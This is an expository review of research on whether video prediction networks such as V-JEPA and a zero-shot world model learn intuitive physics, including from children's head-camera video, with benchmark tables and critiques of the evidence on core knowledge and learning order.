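In the surprise tests, the trained network received the first few frames of a 16- or 32-frame window and predicted the features of the rest. The window moved forward two frames at a time.

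### Which principles V-JEPA learned

Garrido and colleagues used three benchmarks. IntPhys and GRASP consist of simulated scenes, and InfLevel of real ones filmed in a laboratory. The largest V-JEPA judged 98% of pairs correctly on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. The breakdown by principle comes from a smaller version, which the team trained five times and compared with 20 untrained networks:

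| Benchmark | Principle | V-JEPA (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| GRASP | Colour constancy, solidity, collision | no significant gain | |
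| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| InfLevel | Gravity, solidity | no significant gain | |

V-JEPA did best on events involving a single object and worst on interactions between objects. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions such as collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may need to handle objects itself. The failures on InfLevel probably have a different cause. Its videos show features of the container, such as whether a cup has a bottom, well before the test. V-JEPA processes only a few seconds of video at a time, so it can't use the earlier scene.

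The IntPhys result is the most secure. On the benchmark's private test set, with 3,600 videos per principle, the largest V-JEPA made errors on fewer than 1% of pairs, compared with 12.5% to 30% for people. Judging single videos is harder. If one possible and one impossible video are drawn at random, V-JEPA ranks them in the wrong order 19% of the time for permanence and 30% for continuity, compared with 24% and 38% for people. When an object jumps behind a screen instead of in plain view, V-JEPA's error rate for continuity rises to 44%, close to guessing, and people do no better.

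The GRASP results are less stable. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports only 50.7% for the original V-JEPA, with two frames of context and fourteen predicted frames in every test. Garrido and colleagues had found that fixing the context at two frames did little harm, so other differences in scoring probably also contribute to the low result. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) reports 97% on IntPhys but 53% on GRASP for a version of V-JEPA 2, the successor network.

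Garrido and colleagues also tested VideoMAEv2, which fills in hidden pixels, and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three scored only slightly above untrained networks. But the test was different for the language models, which had to identify the impossible video in words. Gemini did not choose a video in 10–15% of cases, which the team counted as errors.

### Masks, video and network size

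Garrido and colleagues then changed one factor at a time and repeated the IntPhys test. Hiding 90% of the blocks at random, instead of large areas, lowered the score by about 5 points, compared with about 20 points when V-JEPA's features are used to classify actions. Always hiding the last quarter of the clip in addition to the large areas seemed to lower the score, even though it makes training more like the test.

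The choice of videos mattered more. V-JEPA scored almost at chance when trained on Something-Something v2, a collection of clips of people handling things. Clips of sports and other activities worked better, and tutorials from the HowTo100M collection worked best. The amount of video doesn't explain the difference, because training on a random 0.1% of HowTo100M, or 128 hours, still gave more than 70% on every principle, and Something-Something v2 contains a comparable amount.

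The claim that a week of video is enough is based on this small sample. However, the team kept total training constant at the equivalent of 30 years of viewing, so the network went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times. The result shows that V-JEPA can learn from videos with little variety, but not that it can learn with little training. Keeping a short middle part of every video worked worse than keeping fewer complete videos, so variety of movement within a scene may matter more than the number of scenes.

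Larger networks did better, but one with 115 million weights still scored above 85% on pairs of videos. Size made more difference for single videos, where the smaller of two versions misranked about 40% of object permanence cases and the larger misranked 19%.

### Does this make core knowledge unnecessary?

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can acquire intuitive physics through a general learning principle, without hardwired core knowledge. The untrained networks scored near chance on IntPhys, which supports an important part of this conclusion because it shows that the architecture doesn't supply the expectation that objects persist.

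It could still make that expectation easy to learn. Every version of V-JEPA in these experiments cuts video into blocks that span two frames, so even the smallest unit of input can contain movement. Each also receives a position code for height, width and time. The task, filling in hidden parts of a scene from visible ones, resembles the problem of an object behind a screen. These are all inductive biases, though none amounts to an innate idea of an object. The experiments vary the masks, the videos and the size of the network, but don't compare V-JEPA with a different kind of architecture trained on the same videos.

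Garrido and colleagues consider prediction in feature space the key ingredient. Their main evidence is that VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, failed, but it was also trained on different data. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) weakens the contrast between feature and pixel prediction. It reports 85% on the original IntPhys for Cosmos-4B, which it groups with the pixel predictors because the network's features are used to generate images. Unlike VideoMAEv2, Cosmos is trained directly to predict the future. The slowly moving target is also dispensable, since *Rethinking JEPA* finds similar abilities when a frozen teacher network supplies the features.

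V-JEPA also succeeded without built-in object representations, where PLATO's flat version mostly failed. But the two models differ in many ways, including the amount of training and the use of natural or simulated video, so the comparison can't show which difference was decisive. V-JEPA shows that a learner can get these expectations from video, at least with decades' worth of viewing. Spelke's claim is about infants, who at a few months old have seen far less, and Wood's chicks passed their tests without having seen one object hide another.

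### Moving cameras and longer gaps

High scores on IntPhys prompted a harder benchmark, IntPhys 2. Its 1,416 videos show detailed scenes with moving shadows, and objects stay out of view for longer. Some videos hide the object by turning the camera away and back instead of covering the object with a screen. The benchmark tests the principles of permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape and structure), continuity and solidity, and the videos again come in sets of four.

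| | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | not given | 96.4 | 92.4 |

For most models, the main-set score is the best of about a dozen settings, so the true gap between models and people is slightly larger. The predictive networks are also near chance with a fixed camera, so camera movement can't be the whole problem. Bordes and colleagues consider short memory a notable cause. Su and colleagues got a similarly low result with a V-JEPA trained on footage from children's head cameras.

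V-JEPA 2's features may contain information about the violations that its surprise score doesn't reflect. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* by training linear probes on the features to separate possible from impossible videos in IntPhys 2. The probes reached 57.9% on new scenes, against 49.2% for VideoMAEv2 and 50.0% for simple pixel statistics. So the features contain some relevant information, but even a probe trained on the right answers extracts little of it.

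### Surprised by what?

Hristov and colleagues also checked whether V-JEPA 2's surprise depends on physics. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In one continuation the ball stops at the height of the platform, which is possible only if the platform is there. In the other it keeps falling, which is possible only through the opening.

V-JEPA 2's average surprise was higher when the object stopped, whether it was over the opening or the platform. This looks like an understanding of support over the opening, but it is wrong over the platform, where the object should stop. When Hristov and colleagues used a single surprise threshold to classify videos as impossible, accuracy was 81% over the opening and 27% over the platform.

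A preference of this kind can't explain the IntPhys scores, because the benchmark's sets of four videos cancel it out. The 98% score for support on GRASP is more doubtful. If most of the impossible videos in that test show an object that fails to fall, a network whose prediction error rises when objects stop would score very well without any concept of support.

In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) looked for the source of the surprise within the picture. Using the test videos made for PLATO, they marked the blocks where each violation becomes visible and compared the prediction errors there with the average over the whole scene. For continuity, counting only the marked blocks raised the accuracy of a large V-JEPA from about 68% to 73%. It lowered the accuracy of a small V-JEPA trained on a child's-eye view from about 80% to 54%, so most of the small network's apparent success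 came from elsewhere in the scene. For directional inertia, all four V-JEPA networks stayed below 50% by either measure, whereas PLATO had reached 73%. PLATO had a considerable advantage, however, because its training videos came from the same simulator as the tests.

### A box a few millimetres from falling

A network can register an impossible event as surprising after seeing it, yet still be unable to predict what will happen. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined prediction in 11 video generators, which generate a continuation from a single starting image and a text prompt. It used pairs of nearly identical images with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a box stays on a table when its centre of mass lies just inside the edge and falls when it lies just outside. The prompt describes the scene and names both outcomes but doesn't give the rule that determines which one occurs.

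The basic test has 300 such pairs from 25 tasks, half simulated and half based on photographs or realistic images. Two language models report what happens in each generated video. A pair counts as solved only if both models report the correct outcome for both videos. Random choices would solve a quarter of the pairs, or about 37 of 150.

| Video generator | Real pairs solved (of 150) | Simulated pairs solved (of 150) | Simulated pairs with the same outcome twice |
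|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 47 | 8 | 100 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 38 | 5 | 111 |
| Wan2.2 | 37 | 5 | 85 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 34 | 8 | 95 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 33 | 8 | 80 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 26 | 5 | 74 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 24 | 8 | 65 |
| VPP2 | 22 | 2 | 91 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 17 | 4 | 89 |
| LingBot-Video | 15 | 4 | 36 |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 14 | 3 | 31 |

Most generators score below chance because they usually generate the same outcome for both images, which guarantees at least one mistake. Unclear videos and disagreements between the judges also count as failures, so the comparison with chance is a little harsh. For CogVideoX1.5, these cases account for 115 of the 150 simulated pairs.

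The second test avoids this problem by comparing each generator with itself. It uses four images in which the box moves outwards in equal steps, and only the middle step crosses the tipping point. A generator that is sensitive to the tipping point should change its outcome mainly at that step. For every generator, the difference between how often the outcome changed at the middle step and at the outer steps was between −0.07 and +0.07, indistinguishable from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a language model that answered in words from the same images, changed its answer on 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the outer ones.

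In the third test, Luo and colleagues tested 30 positions around the tipping point. The three video generators they tried hardly responded to the changes, even far from the tipping point. So the information is in the image, but the generators don't use it. When the prompt stated the correct outcome, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 solved 73.7% of all pairs, up from 18.3%, so it can often draw the right outcome when told what it is.

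Gemini 4 Argon, answering directly in words, solved 87.3% of the real pairs. With code to measure distances in the image, it solved 93.3% and made only three errors on the 480 images of the third test. Adding a physics simulator changed its answer in only 4 of 761 cases. The hard part was measuring the scene, so Luo and colleagues propose that one system measure the scene, a simulator compute the movement where necessary, and a video model draw it. This resembles PLATO's earlier separation of perception from prediction.

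The Flip Test results show that models trained on enormous amounts of video can produce convincing motion without reliably capturing what causes it. They don't contradict V-JEPA's success on IntPhys, because V-JEPA was not among the 11 models and the two tests measure different things. In the Flip Test, a generator has to determine a precise position from a single image, which contains no movement, whereas in IntPhys V-JEPA receives several frames and then responds to what follows.

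### Speed and direction, layer by layer

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examined which aspects of motion V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 encode by fitting linear probes to every layer of the trained encoders. The probes were trained on simulated videos of a ball rolling in eight directions at seven speeds, and others of a ball accelerating.

The probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, the probes' accuracy at telling possible from impossible IntPhys videos rose from near 50% to between 85% and 95%. All these signals were strongest in the middle layers and weaker towards the output.

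Layers before that point already contain traces of direction, but these are tied to particular places in the picture. In the large V-JEPA 2, a direction probe trained on one half of the picture begins to work on the other half around layer 8 of 24. Speed may be easier to read early because a fast ball passes through more blocks than a slow one. An average over all blocks could reveal this difference without showing which way the ball went. Running the same probes on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the speed signal comes from the input format alone.

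Many units in the middle layers respond to the ball's direction θ along a smooth curve:

activity = b₀ + b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ

A unit with equal positive values of b₁ and b₂ responds most strongly at 45 degrees. The preferred directions of different units cover the whole circle, much like those of motion-sensitive cells in monkeys' brains. The code is also highly redundant. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe to read direction from the activity, removed the information the probe used, and trained another. They could repeat this 40 to 50 times before the signal was gone.

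Changing the encoded direction therefore requires changing many components together. Altering only one had little effect. After the researchers altered the components used by 20 successive probes, the direction decoded by a separate probe was within 12 degrees of the intended one on average, compared with 83 degrees before. This shows that they changed the code, but because they measured the change with a probe, it doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 would have predicted a ball moving in the new direction.

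Another intervention comes closer to showing what the network needs. In the layers where direction becomes readable, Joseph and colleagues stopped blocks from attending to others nearby in space, in time or both. They then measured again how well the probes performed, and also tested object recognition in still photographs.

| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | IntPhys (%) | Still photographs (%) |
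|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Nearby in space (up to 7 blocks) | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Nearby in time (up to 3 steps) | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Both (up to 3 blocks and 1 step) | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Recognition of still photographs barely declines, so the damage is fairly specific to motion. Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction and the IntPhys judgement depend on the same local processing, but the table suggests that they do so in different ways. Removing attention to nearby moments reduces IntPhys to chance but leaves most of the direction signal, while the combined removal almost destroys the direction signal and leaves IntPhys above chance.

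The two kinds of probe also use sets of components that overlap no more than random sets would. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence against a built-in "physics engine", a single set of quantities such as position and velocity used for every physical judgement. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because detecting that a cube has turned into a cone doesn't require information about which way it was moving.

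Because a trained network processes each clip layer by layer, speed can be readable in an earlier layer than direction even if the network didn't learn speed first. The order of learning is the order in which abilities appear from checkpoint to checkpoint, and training adjusts all the layers at once. An early layer can pass on useful information even while its weights are still random, so a later layer could start to encode direction before the early ones have learned much.

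Xu and Cai followed checkpoints of the small V-JEPA trained on video from children's head cameras. During training, its accuracy improved only modestly, but in the pairs it judged correctly, its surprise at the place of the violation grew. Stronger surprise doesn't show whether any rule behind the answers changed. Applying Joseph and colleagues' probes for speed and direction to such checkpoints would show which of the two the network learns first.

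## What can a network learn from a child's own visual experience, and does its order matter?

V-JEPA reached its high scores after the equivalent of 30 years of viewing, mostly of video shot from an adult's position. Infants have only months of experience, much of it in one home and from a low, often moving viewpoint. Several research groups have recorded this view with cameras on children's heads. Training a network on these recordings is a fairer test of how much a child could learn just by watching.

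### Video from a child's head

Two collections supply most of the data. SAYCam contains 472 hours of video from three children, who each wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The 2025 release of BabyView contains 868 hours from 34 children, most of them between five months and three years old. Infants' views differ dramatically from those of adults (*The BabyView dataset*, 2024), so a model trained on ordinary internet video provides little evidence about what a child could learn.

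In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) used SAYCam to test how much of children's early knowledge generic learning could explain. Their networks learned useful visual categories from SAYCam without labels. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) extended the approach to movement. Its models, trained on one child's recordings, could fill in missing video and learn to recognise actions from only a few labelled examples. Ideally, though, a model of infant learning should need no labelled examples, because a child gets none showing, say, which pixels belong to a cup.

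### One frame and a tenth of the next

Khai Loong Aw and colleagues at Stanford University propose such a model in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. "Zero-shot" means the network performs a task without training or examples for that task. The network is trained only to predict one video frame from another.

The two frames are between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. A program divides each into 1,024 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The network, a transformer, receives the whole first frame and about 102 randomly chosen patches of the second, or 10%. It must predict the rest, and training minimises

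loss = average of ‖actual second frame − predicted second frame‖²

The network needs both inputs to predict the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like but not where it is going. A ball in mid-air could be moving either way, and the child's head could be turning. The scattered patches of the second frame show too little to reconstruct a ball or a room, but a few are enough to show how far each thing has shifted. The easiest way to make the prediction is therefore to take appearance from the first frame and motion from the patches, so the network can learn to separate the two without explicit instruction.

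Aw and colleagues measured how much the patches contribute, using video clips from outside the children's recordings. They scored the prediction only on patches the network never received. Compared with giving the network no patches of the second frame, giving it 10 patches cut the error by 65%, and giving it 10% of the patches cut the error by 90%.

### Moving a dot, moving a patch

The trained network predicts frames, but it doesn't output motion, depth or objects. To extract them, Aw and colleagues make a small change to the input and see how the prediction changes. Their method has three steps, which they call perturb, compare and aggregate.

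The simplest case is optical flow, the shift of each visible point from one frame to the next. To find where a point x has gone:

1. **Perturb:** Draw a small white dot on the first frame at x.
2. **Compare:** Run the network with and without the dot, using the same patches of the second frame both times, and subtract one prediction from the other.
3. **Aggregate:** Find the location where the difference is largest. The flow is that location minus x.

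Suppose the dot is on a rolling ball at position (100, 80), and the two predictions differ most at (112, 80). The network has predicted that the dot moves with the ball, so the flow at (100, 80) is (12, 0), or 12 pixels to the right.

The program can find an object in a single image by having the network predict how the scene would look if part of it moved. Given a picture of a mug on a table, the program copies one patch of the mug into a second frame, 30 pixels further right, and hides the rest of that frame. The network then predicts the hidden patches. If it has learned that mugs move in one piece, it predicts the whole mug 30 pixels to the right and the table unmoved. The program uses the dot method to compute the flow between the real picture and the predicted one. Points on the mug have moved about 30 pixels and points on the table about zero, so a threshold between the two separates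 them. The program repeats this in eight directions and combines the results.

A shifted patch could also mean that the camera has turned, in which case the table should shift too. The program rules out a camera turn by showing the corners of the picture in their original positions.

The program estimates depth from a pair of images taken side by side, like the views of two eyes. It computes the flow from the left image to the right one, and points that shift more are nearer. For physical events, the program shows the network where a hand ends up, and the network predicts what happens to the objects around the hand.

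### What the children's video was enough for

The table compares a 170-million-weight version with V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, both of which Aw and colleagues trained on the same children's video. DINOv3 learns from single images, so it has no access to motion. Neither of these two networks has a built-in way to answer the questions, so the researchers matched features. For flow, for example, they looked for the patch of the second frame whose features were most similar to those of the point in question. The last row gives the best specialised system for each task, trained with labels and, for flow, limited to the same two frames.

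| Network | Training video | Flow (%) | Depth (%) | Segmentation (%) | Physical events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot World Model | BabyView, 868 hours | 61.6 | 94.2 | 49.6 | 94 |
| Zero-shot World Model | Varied video, about 7,000 hours | 71.3 | 98.1 | 52.2 | 98 |
| V-JEPA 2 | BabyView | 21.5 | 68.0 | 37.3 | 37 |
| DINOv3 | BabyView | 34.9 | 72.8 | 48.4 | not tested |
| Best specialised system | Labelled data | 62.5 | 100 | 62.2 | none |

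The flow score is the share of points located correctly, averaged over tolerances from 1 to 16 pixels. The depth task is a choice between two points, so guessing scores 50%. The segmentation score is the area where the predicted and true objects overlap, divided by the total area they cover together.

The results for flow and depth are impressive for a network trained without labels. The segmentation result is less impressive, because DINOv3 comes within about a point of it without using motion, and does better (51.9%) with larger images. This segmentation test therefore doesn't require knowing that objects move in one piece.

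The physical events are short scenes in which a hand moves one or two objects on a table. They test five things:

- an object moves as a whole;
- an object falls when its support goes;
- an object on top moves with the one below;
- a pushed object pushes the next;
- an object that nothing touches stays put.

A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting frame. This test is lenient, since a network that moved only the hand might often pass. Under a stricter measure, the predicted motion of the object the hand moves must be roughly right. A larger version of the model, with a billion weights, met this standard in 91% of cases, with the lowest scores (83–84%) for support.

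V-JEPA 2's 37% also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers scored it on features rather than pixels. But the publicly released V-JEPA 2, trained on far more video, got 96% on the same measure, so the children's video seems to be the problem. The training had not simply failed, since a linear probe on the child-trained network's features could still classify human actions into 400 kinds with 54% accuracy.

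Aw and colleagues then trained the model on 132 hours of video from a single child aged 9 to 30 months. It did about as well on most tasks as the version trained on all 34 children. The full training run has 200,000 steps of 512 frame pairs each, which is as many pairs as there are frames in about 950 hours of video, or 95 days of a young child's waking life. That amounts to about seven passes over the single child's recordings, far fewer than the 2,000 passes in V-JEPA's experiment with 128 hours.

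### Does the success come from the training or the readout?

The model differs from competing models in both its training and its readout, so the researchers varied the two separately. For training, they replaced the original mask, which leaves all of one frame and 10% of the other visible, with two symmetric masks. One hid 90% of each frame. The other hid 45% of each, which kept the total visible amount the same as in the original. For the readout, they compared the perturbation method with feature matching.

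| Hidden in first and second frame | Flow: matching | Flow: perturbing | Depth: matching | Depth: perturbing | Segmentation: matching | Segmentation: perturbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 90% | 52.6 | 61.6 | 87.2 | 94.2 | 41.7 | 49.6 |
| 90% and 90% | 34.4 | 54.2 | 69.5 | 71.8 | 37.9 | 47.9 |
| 45% and 45% | 12.7 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 73.8 | 16.3 | 21.3 |

The original combination is best on every task, and both halves matter, though how much depends on the task. Hiding 90% of both frames lowers the score by 22 points on depth but by less than two on segmentation. (The depth scores for the two readouts seem to come from partly different sets of images, so the gap between those columns is less certain than the gap between rows.) The architecture, video and number of weights were the same throughout, so the differences between rows come from the training task alone. To predict a mostly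 hidden frame from a complete one, a network has to match parts of one to parts of the other. With symmetric masks, it can get further by filling in the gaps in each frame from what surrounds them.

This is quite a strong inductive bias towards motion. It is also very easy to specify, since it only requires a rule about which patches to hide.

### Which ability comes first?

Aw and colleagues tested the model at nine checkpoints. For each ability they computed the share of its learnable gain:

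share = (score − floor) / (best score − floor)

The table gives the percentage of training needed to reach 80% of the gain from the floor to the best score. The floor is 50% for depth and physical events, and the untrained network's score for flow and segmentation. For depth, where the best score is about 94%, the network reaches 80% of the gain when it scores about 85%.

| Ability | 50% of gain | 80% of gain | 95% interval for 80% of gain |
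|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 to 15.1 |
| Physical events | 5.4 | 8.7 | 8.4 to 9.0 |
| Flow | 3.6 | 17.4 | 5.3 to 63.6 |
| Segmentation | 12.6 | at least 69.8 | still rising |

The paper describes this as a progressive, staged emergence, but gives several important caveats. The order partly reflects differences between the tests in difficulty, scoring and ceilings, as it did for BERT's language tasks. It also depends on the threshold, because flow reaches 50% of its gain before physical events do, but reaches 80% after them. The intervals for depth, physical events and flow overlap. The early checkpoints fall at 2.5%, 5% and 10% of training, so figures such as 4.6% and 8.7% are interpolated.

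The order in which the network passes the tests can be misleading. It passes the depth test before the flow test, but the program computes depth from flow, so the network cannot have mastered depth before it had any flow. It can pass the depth test earlier because judging which of two points is nearer only requires knowing roughly which one shifts more, whereas the flow test requires an exact location.

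Segmentation does come last on both thresholds, again partly because the readout requires a convincing imagined movement and then accurate flow. The curves show rising scores, whereas a stage in the sense of the bottle or footbridge experiments would require a period of systematic wrong answers, which the benchmarks were not designed to detect.

### How much is built in?

Aw and colleagues call their position architectural nativism, and they count the readout programs as part of the innate machinery. They suggest that evolution could have wired the readouts into the brain as fixed circuits, since a short program fits into a genome more easily than a store of facts about objects, but they leave open whether a child might learn them instead. They think the results challenge stronger nativists, who claim that the concepts are innate too.

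A nativist could fairly reply that the concept of an object is built into the readout. The segmentation program defines an object as whatever moves together when one part of it moves, which is close to what Spelke's core system is supposed to contain. Aw and colleagues answer that any readout, including feature matching, has to specify how to do the task. That is true, but accepting it means counting some of the content as innate. The network does learn which things in a picture would move together, and no readout could supply that.

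The larger gap is object permanence, which is central to the dispute over core knowledge. A predictor that receives two frames less than half a second apart cannot remember a ball behind a screen, so the researchers did not test for object permanence. They argue that such tests mainly measure memory and that a failure would be hard to interpret. But a model that lacks object permanence is weak evidence against the claim that the ability is innate.

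The main benchmark also doesn't test whether the model expects heavy things to be harder to move. A first attempt with 12 scenes looks promising. When the program moved a heavy-looking object into a light one, the network predicted that the light one would shift. When it moved the light one into the heavy one, the network predicted that the heavy one would stay put. But these results came from a single run and were judged by eye. The network also gives only one prediction per scene, so if a struck object might either stay or slide, the prediction with the lowest squared error is a blurred average of the two outcomes.

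### Is watching enough?

Su and colleagues were more pessimistic in their December 2025 opinion paper. They trained a V-JEPA with 215 million weights on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys 2, the harder benchmark with longer gaps and moving cameras. They also tested three other networks for comparison.

| Network | Training video | IntPhys 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50 |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53 |
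| V-JEPA | Online tutorials, 128 hours | 54 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over a million hours of mixed video | 52 |
| People | | 96 |

They conclude that more video, or more childlike video, may not be enough for current designs. Networks may also need information about the learner's own actions and movements, such as a child has when she turns her head. They note that BabyView might help because its cameras also recorded acceleration.

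The experiment doesn't really support a conclusion about childlike video, though. All four networks score within a few points of guessing, so the test can't show which training video is better. Even the network that Garrido and colleagues trained on tutorials scores this low, although it had done well on the original IntPhys. The SAYCam network was also smaller than the other V-JEPAs and trained for 12,000 steps, a fifth of the original schedule. Testing it on the original IntPhys would have been more informative.

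The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Both find that V-JEPA learns little about physics from children's video, and the Stanford results suggest that a network can learn much more from it with a different training task, at least about events that end within half a second. The Stanford results also give some support to the suggestion about movement. The Zero-shot World Model trains on images alone, but when its readout shows the network unmoved corners or borders, it supplies the kind of information that a child would get from her sense of balance. Whether children's video is enough to learn that hidden objects persist remains open, because the one model that learns well from it has no memory.

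### Does it help to start with the youngest?

Children also get their experience in a fixed order. To test whether the network could learn this way, Aw and colleagues trained it on the single child's video in order of age, in one pass. They shuffled the ten-second clips only within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day. The results on all tasks were similar to those with fully shuffled video. So the order brought no benefit, but it also didn't make the network forget what it had learned from earlier months, which is a common problem when data arrive in sequence.

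In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues found that order does matter. They used recordings from much younger children, about 40 hours each from infants of 2–4, 6–8 and 10–12 months. They trained VideoMAE networks in three stages of 5,000 steps. Some networks started with the youngest group, some started with the oldest, and others saw a random mixture throughout. After each stage, they tested how well the network's features identified ten kinds of everyday action with objects, by giving each clip the label of its nearest neighbour. An untrained network scored 10.1%, about the same as chance.

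| Order | After stage 1 (%) | After stage 2 (%) | After stage 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first | 14.9 | 21.3 | 21.8 |
| Oldest first | 10.1 | 10.7 | 17.7 |
| Random mixture | 11.7 | 16.5 | 20.7 |

Starting with the youngest gave the best result, but it beat the mixture by only about one point and the reverse order by about four. On a second set of 101 actions, mostly filmed from an observer's viewpoint, the final scores were 24.2% for youngest first, 22.8% for the mixture and 20.8% for the reverse order.

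The reverse order may have done worst simply because that network had less useful training. The middle column shows that after two of its three stages, it was hardly better than an untrained network. It learned almost everything in the last stage, when it received the video from the youngest infants. Consistent with this, Sheybani and colleagues found that the effect of order shrinks with more training steps. The effect also nearly disappeared when they replaced plain gradient descent with AdamW, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight. The Stanford team used AdamW, which may be one reason age order made no difference in their study. Another may be that the child in their data was already nine months old at the start.

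The youngest infants' video is so useful because it is slow and simple. A two-month-old cannot sit up or crawl, so the view changes little from one moment to the next and contains few edges. When Sheybani and colleagues evened out these differences, by repeating single frames and by picking frames with a similar number of edges, most of the natural order's advantage disappeared. On this evidence, the child's age matters only because it affects the statistics of the video. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby*, an account of this line of research, describes the early input as a possible scaffold, which makes it easier to learn what stays the same before reaching and crawling make the view change faster.

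### From blurred and grey to sharp and coloured

Infants' eyesight changes, as do their surroundings. Newborns see a blurred and nearly colourless world, which sharpens over the first year. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by processing the training images. For the first 30% of training, the images went from blurred to sharp and from almost grey to full colour in five steps each. The remaining 70% used ordinary images. Throughout training, the network also learned to produce similar features for neighbouring video frames. A control network received the same blurred and grey images in random order during the first phase.

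Most of their tests concern object recognition, but one is about space. It shows a computer-drawn scene with a green arrow and a red ball and asks which is closer. After training on one child's SAYCam video, with a linear probe to read out the answer, four combinations of learning method and architecture gave these scores, where guessing gives 50%:

| Method and architecture | Natural order (%) | Random order (%) | Ordinary training (%) |
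|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 72.5 | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| SimCLR, convolutional | 68.6 | 61.8 | 63.9 |
| DINO, transformer | 78.9 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| DINO, convolutional | 66.9 | 60.8 | 64.1 |

The natural order improved results by 3 to 7 points in every case. This is a good comparison because both networks finish with the same long period of ordinary images, so practising on sharp images last can't explain the better result. Ordinary training is a weaker control because it also lacked the rule about neighbouring frames.

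Two of Cai and colleagues' conclusions go beyond their data. They report that a network trained on images that went from blurred to sharp behaves like an infant at a visual cliff, a glass floor over a drop, because it judged the depth correctly in simulated views. But there were only three views with two possible answers each, so guessing would get all three right one time in eight. They also infer that infants' sense of depth in pictures is not innate, because the network's accuracy rose sharply around the fifth pass through the data. But a network that starts with random weights can only acquire a sense of depth by learning, so this rise is not evidence about what infants start with.

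Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, spread the process over a simulated 25 years and added contrast, since infants also miss faint differences between light and dark. They measured whether a network classifies images by shape or by texture when the two conflict, as in a picture of an aeroplane with the skin of an elephant. A standard network chose the shape in 34% of such decisions, and networks trained on the developmental diet chose it in 70% to 90%, depending on the settings. People choose it about 96% of the time. Contrast alone raised the figure to 73%, while blur alone raised it only to 41%.

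Most of this gain doesn't obviously depend on order, since degraded images could favour shape whenever they appear. Lu and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the same degradations. From about 20 simulated months onwards, networks that received them in the natural order relied more on shape than networks that received them shuffled. Order therefore affected how the networks recognised objects, but this result doesn't show whether the natural order would also make them better at judging where things are or how they move.

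### When early blur does lasting harm

An older experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a network to classify small photographs, which they blurred at first to imitate a cataract. They then removed the blur and trained for another 160 passes through the data. If the blur had lasted longer than about 40 to 60 passes, the network never recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained without blur. When they blurred the images for only 40 passes and varied the starting point, the damage was greatest around pass 30 and close to zero later. This resembles a critical period in animals, a time early in life when poor input causes permanent damage.

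The amount of blur and the way it was removed probably explain the difference. Achille and colleagues shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which left hardly any detail, and kept the blur constant until they removed it all at once. Cai's images were much larger, lost less detail and grew sharper in steps, with no blur left after 25 passes. The studies also measured different things. One of Lu's networks relied on shape 83% of the time, but its accuracy on ordinary images was about four percentage points lower than the standard network's, so a network can rely more on shape while losing some accuracy.

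Neural networks can have critical periods even though they lack the chemical changes in the ageing brain that biologists usually use to explain them. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds these periods in networks that only multiply and add, and traces them to the number of layers and the structure of the data. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) gave a network two "eyes" and blurred one of them for a while. After the blur was removed, the network's units still carried information only from the eye that had been good from the start, much as in people with a lazy eye. The course of training can therefore affect a network permanently, even if the later data are perfect.

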